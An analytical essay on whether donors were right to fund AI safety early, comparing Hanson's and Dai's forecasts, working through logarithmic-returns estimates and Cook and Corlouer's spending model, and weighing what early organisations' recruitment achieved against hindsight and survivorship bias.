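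Dai's prediction has come true. By 2026 funders had far more money than before, but too few experienced researchers to hire and too few staff to choose grants. Donors who had saved until then could add to that money, but they could not buy the ten years of experience that someone recruited in 2014 would have had.

### How Hanson's forecast has fared

In the 2019 interview, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He distrusted AI researchers' usual estimate of 40 or 50 years, and preferred to ask them how far their own specialities had come in the past 20 years. He told Dai that AGI "isn't remotely close". When Dai quoted a forecast of a 35% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 20 years, Hanson called it crazy and said he would happily bet against it.

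He has not lost that bet yet. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes in its evidence that AI still struggles to run a business, and gives four reasons why AGI could still take a long time. But a century now looks far too long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected too little. The heads of AI companies were the only group that mostly expected too much, and they overestimated progress only slightly.

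In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of office and other knowledge jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. Ord is more cautious. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His range is unusually wide, but it leaves only about a 10% chance that such AI is more than a century away.

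Hanson's rule was that people should build a field only shortly before they need it. If a field takes ten or twenty years to build, and researchers needed this one by the mid-2020s, his rule implies that they should have started between about 2005 and 2015. With a better forecast of when the field would be needed, he would have had good reason to join the people he was criticising.

He was closer to right about how AI would develop. It has improved in visible steps, and researchers have learned most of what they know about its failures from real systems. So his advice to wait for concrete designs was fairly sound for technical research but bad for training researchers. Public fatigue with false alarms has also been less of a problem than he feared, partly because capable AI arrived before people had heard many decades of warnings.

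### A worked estimate

A rough calculation shows how much the early donors could have gained or lost by not waiting. It uses a method of valuing research that Cotton-Barratt explained in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*.

Suppose a problem could cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion to solve, and nobody knows where in this range the cost lies. One reasonable guess is that each tenfold step is equally likely, so there is a one in three chance that the cost is between $1 million and $10 million, and the same chance that it is between $100 million and $1 billion. Raising total spending from $1 million to $10 million therefore adds as much to the chance of solving the problem as raising it from $100 million to $1 billion, at a hundredth of the cost.

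Benefits that grow in this way are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt extended the idea from single problems to whole research fields. If *R* is spending on the field and *k* is a constant that reflects how much the field can achieve:

benefit = *k* × ln *R* + a constant

value of the next dollar = *k* ÷ *R*

So in a field one-tenth the size, the next dollar does ten times as much good.

The AI safety field spent $1.75 million in 2014. For 2026, suppose that it spends $200 million. This is an illustrative figure, and deliberately a low one, since the grants that funders expect to make in 2026 could support over $900 million of spending a year. A low figure makes the early dollar look less impressive. The value of the next dollar falls between the two years by a factor of:

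200 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 114

But a donor who waited would have had more to give. At a return of 7% a year, a dollar from 2014 grows over 12 years to:

1.07<sup>12</sup> ≈ $2.25

The early dollar therefore does this many times as much good as the same dollar saved until 2026:

114 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 51

This assumes that work from 2014 is still as useful as work from 2026, which is far too generous. But spending early breaks even with saving if only 1/51 of the work it paid for, or about 2%, stays useful. If early research keeps a tenth of its value, roughly Ord's pessimistic figure, spending early still beats saving by five to one.

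### When the answer changes

The result survives some changes to the assumptions much better than others.

| Change to the estimate | Early dollar's value relative to a saved one | Share of early work that must stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 2% |
| The field spends $900 million in 2026 | 228 | 0.4% |
| Savings grow by 20% a year | 13 | 8% |
| The next dollar's value falls only with the square root of spending | 4.7 | 21% |
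| Savings grow by 20% and the square-root rule applies | 1.2 | 83% |
| Every year's spending adds to one shared total | 0.44 | Cannot break even |

If only the investment return changed, savings would have to grow by 48% a year for 12 years to match the value of a dollar spent early. Some cryptocurrency investors did at least that well for long periods, but no donor in 2014 could have counted on it.

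How quickly returns diminish matters more. Under the square-root rule, making a field 100 times larger cuts the value of the next dollar to a tenth, rather than to a hundredth as under logarithmic returns. As *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, logarithmic returns are an extra assumption, which holds only if a problem stays equally important and equally easy to make progress on as people spend more. AI safety became easier to make progress on, because researchers in 2026 can experiment on capable AI systems and those in 2014 could not. Later dollars are therefore probably worth more than the logarithmic formula implies.

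The last row of the table is the most serious challenge to the case for starting early. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the good a dollar does depends on the total people will spend on the problem before they need the answer, not on what they spend in a single year. A dollar spent in 2014 therefore does as much good as a dollar spent in 2026, so the donor should have saved the 2014 dollar and spent the resulting $2.25 later.

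The 51-fold figure is right only if each year brings opportunities that nobody can buy later. Examples include research that has to happen in sequence and recruiting, since someone who joins in 2014 can train other people for the next 12 years. But if a team in 2026 could produce a piece of early research from scratch just as easily, donors gained nothing by paying for it early. The estimate therefore supports early spending on growth much more strongly than early spending on research, as Ord also concluded.

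Early spending also looks worse if some of the work did harm, for example by helping to start the AI companies that sped up the technology. Suppose 10% of the early work stays useful. If the harm cancels half of this benefit, an early dollar goes from being worth about 5 saved dollars to about 2.5. If it cancels four-fifths, saving would have been just as good. If the harm exceeds the benefit, not spending the money at all would have been better. The field's small size then no longer counts in favour of early spending, because the extra influence it gave each dollar could also have increased the damage.

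The same formula shows why a case for the next dollar is not a case for a fortune. Every dollar that a donor adds makes the following one less valuable. If a tenth of the work stays useful, spending in 2014 beats saving only until the field reaches about $9 million a year:

0.1 × 200 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 8.9

That is five times what the field spent in 2014, and close to the $10.5 million forecast for 2017. So the early field was probably too small, but by a few million dollars a year rather than hundreds of millions. Even this assumes there were good people to hire. The Singularity Institute had no immediate plans for extra money in early 2011, and Alexander reported in 2015 that, after Elon Musk promised $10 million, some people in the field no longer considered money the main obstacle.

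### A more detailed model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how quickly funders should spend, at a time when funders had much more money. They modelled the funders as one organisation with about $4 billion for AI safety, which decides each year how much to spend on research and on influencing AI developers, and how much to save. A computer then searches for the schedule with the best chance of a good outcome.

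In most of the scenarios modelled, the best schedule spent 5% to 35% of the money each year, with the highest rates if AGI was likely to come soon. The funders were spending at most 3%. The recommended schedule typically did 5% to 15% better than spending only the investment returns, so a funder who spent at the wrong rate would still get most of the benefit.

Some of Cook and Corlouer's assumptions can also replace the cruder ones in the 2014 estimate. They guessed that doubling a year's spending produces 1.23 times as much new research or 1.15 times as much new influence. They also guessed that research loses about 3% of its value each year as methods change, and that influence loses about 25% because the companies that matter may change. On these assumptions, and with 7% growth in savings, a dollar spent on research in 2014 is worth about 8.6 times as much as a dollar saved, while a dollar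 spent on influence only breaks even. Cook and Corlouer also expected influence to become more expensive as others compete for it, which would make buying it early more attractive.

The 3% annual loss is probably too optimistic for research from 2014, much of which did not concern neural networks. At a loss of 12% a year, early research is worth about three times as much as saving. Cook admitted to spending only five minutes each on some of the model's around 40 inputs, so the results are best treated as a check on the simpler estimate.

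When Cook and Corlouer cut the starting money in their model to a tenth, saving became the better choice. The chance of success in the model follows an S-shaped curve, so a small effort hardly improves it, and a poor funder does best to wait until it can afford a large one. This is a caution for anyone who uses the model to defend the early donors, because the field had very little money in 2014. But the model assumes that the funder controls all the money, as does *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, another attempt at the same problem. Early donors did not have to pay for the large effort themselves. If they expected richer donors later, they could spend their own money preparing the field for them.

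Saving also has risks that are easy to leave out of a model. Cook and Corlouer estimated that effective altruists had about $32 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His company went bankrupt less than three weeks after the date on their paper.

### What the early money bought

These calculations depend on how much of the early work stayed useful. A review on the Effective Altruism Forum, written for individual donors, looks at what the first organisations' work up to about 2010 led to. It gives most of the credit to the people they brought in, the reputations they built and the culture they created, and much less to their research.

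The Singularity Institute's early papers convinced some important people to take AI safety seriously, but later technical work built only on the ones about decision theory. LessWrong had more effect, because it led a substantial number of people to make AI safety their career, and its habits of discussion spread through local meetings of its readers. The reviewer could not tell whether the Singularity Summit had achieved anything.

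The Future of Humanity Institute's most valuable product was Nick Bostrom's reputation, which he built over 14 years by writing more than a hundred papers and speaking at conferences before *Superintelligence* came out. A donor who judged the institute in 2008 by its research plans would have missed its value. The institute also employed Ord when he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise part of their income to charity. That organisation helped to start effective altruism.

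The review's most surprising example is GiveWell, which never specialised in AI safety and declined to recommend the Singularity Institute. But it grew into Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. Some of the most effective early donations to AI safety may therefore have come from people who thought they were paying for research on other charities. This is good evidence that early donations can have large effects, but not that donors can predict those effects.

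The reviewer relied partly on personal impressions and did not try to judge whether the effects were good or bad. One effect, a close-knit culture, kept the field going but also made it insular. Still, the findings fit the later history well and suggest that recruitment is the fairest test of what the money achieved.

The Singularity Institute spent about $3.5 million from 2009 to 2012. Suppose this brought 35 people into AI safety who would otherwise have joined five years later. The institute would have paid $100,000 for each of them, or $20,000 for each extra year of work, not counting their later salaries. By comparison, a full-time safety researcher at an AI company cost roughly $300,000 a year in 2016. The figure of 35 is invented, since nobody has counted, but even if the true number was only 10, each extra year would have cost $70,000. The money could have been badly spent only if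 the institute recruited very few people, if those people would soon have joined anyway, or if their later work was harmful.

Ord now makes a similar case from experience in *Broad Timelines*. He recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he did not understand what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to start. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord thinks the community working on transformative AI probably undervalues projects like this, which take five years or more to produce results.

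### Hindsight and the causes that came to nothing

The early donors are much easier to defend in 2026 than they were in 2014. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes a test proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson asks whether he would have agreed, if he had been sent the AI news of September 2026 twenty years earlier, that it looked like the beginning of a singularity. He answers "yes, absolutely". The test is a good way to stop sceptics from changing their standards after the event, but it doesn't show that a reasonable person in 2006 should have expected this news.

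Cotton-Barratt noticed a related difficulty while the outcome was still unknown. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, and somebody sensibly spends twenty years preparing for it. In 99 cases out of 100 it doesn't come, and everyone concludes that the chance was practically zero and the work was wasted. Now that AI has advanced quickly, it is more tempting to make the opposite mistake and think that everyone who prepared for it was wise, even those who had weak reasons or were lucky.

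People also remember the causes that turned out to matter. In the same years, other small groups worried about different distant dangers or promoted technologies such as the space colonies Hanson mentioned, and few people now ask whether their donors spent their money well. A donor in 2014 could not know whether AI safety would matter, and one who saved could later give to whichever cause proved urgent. A fair estimate therefore has to include the chance that the early work would never be needed.

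The 2% threshold makes this easy to do. If a donor in 2014 saw a 20% chance that the world would need the work in time, and expected a tenth of it to stay useful, the early dollar was worth the same as a saved one:

0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

With a 10% chance, saving was better even under a formula that favours early spending. So a careful donor who doubted that AI would arrive soon could reasonably have declined to fund technical research in 2014.

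The case for recruiting was much stronger, because people keep more of their value than papers do. A mathematician who joined to work on decision theory could switch to neural networks in 2017, or leave for another cause if AI safety came to nothing. If half the value of recruiting survived, it was worth funding even if AI safety had only a 4% chance of mattering in time. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

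Survivorship bias also affects the evidence about recruiting. The people who explain how LessWrong or a fellowship brought them into the field are mostly those who stayed. Others may have read the same essays, spent a few years on AI safety and left without accomplishing anything, and they have little reason to write about it. In 2026 someone drew attention to Ord's 2014 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked whether the past decade's resources had gone to the right things. One reader replied that the movement was still short of talent and influence, and had repeatedly taken people and money away from activities that helped it grow. But forum readers are also people who stayed, so they are likely to think well of recruitment. Better evidence would come from tracing everyone who attended the early fellowships and camps, including those who went on to do something else.
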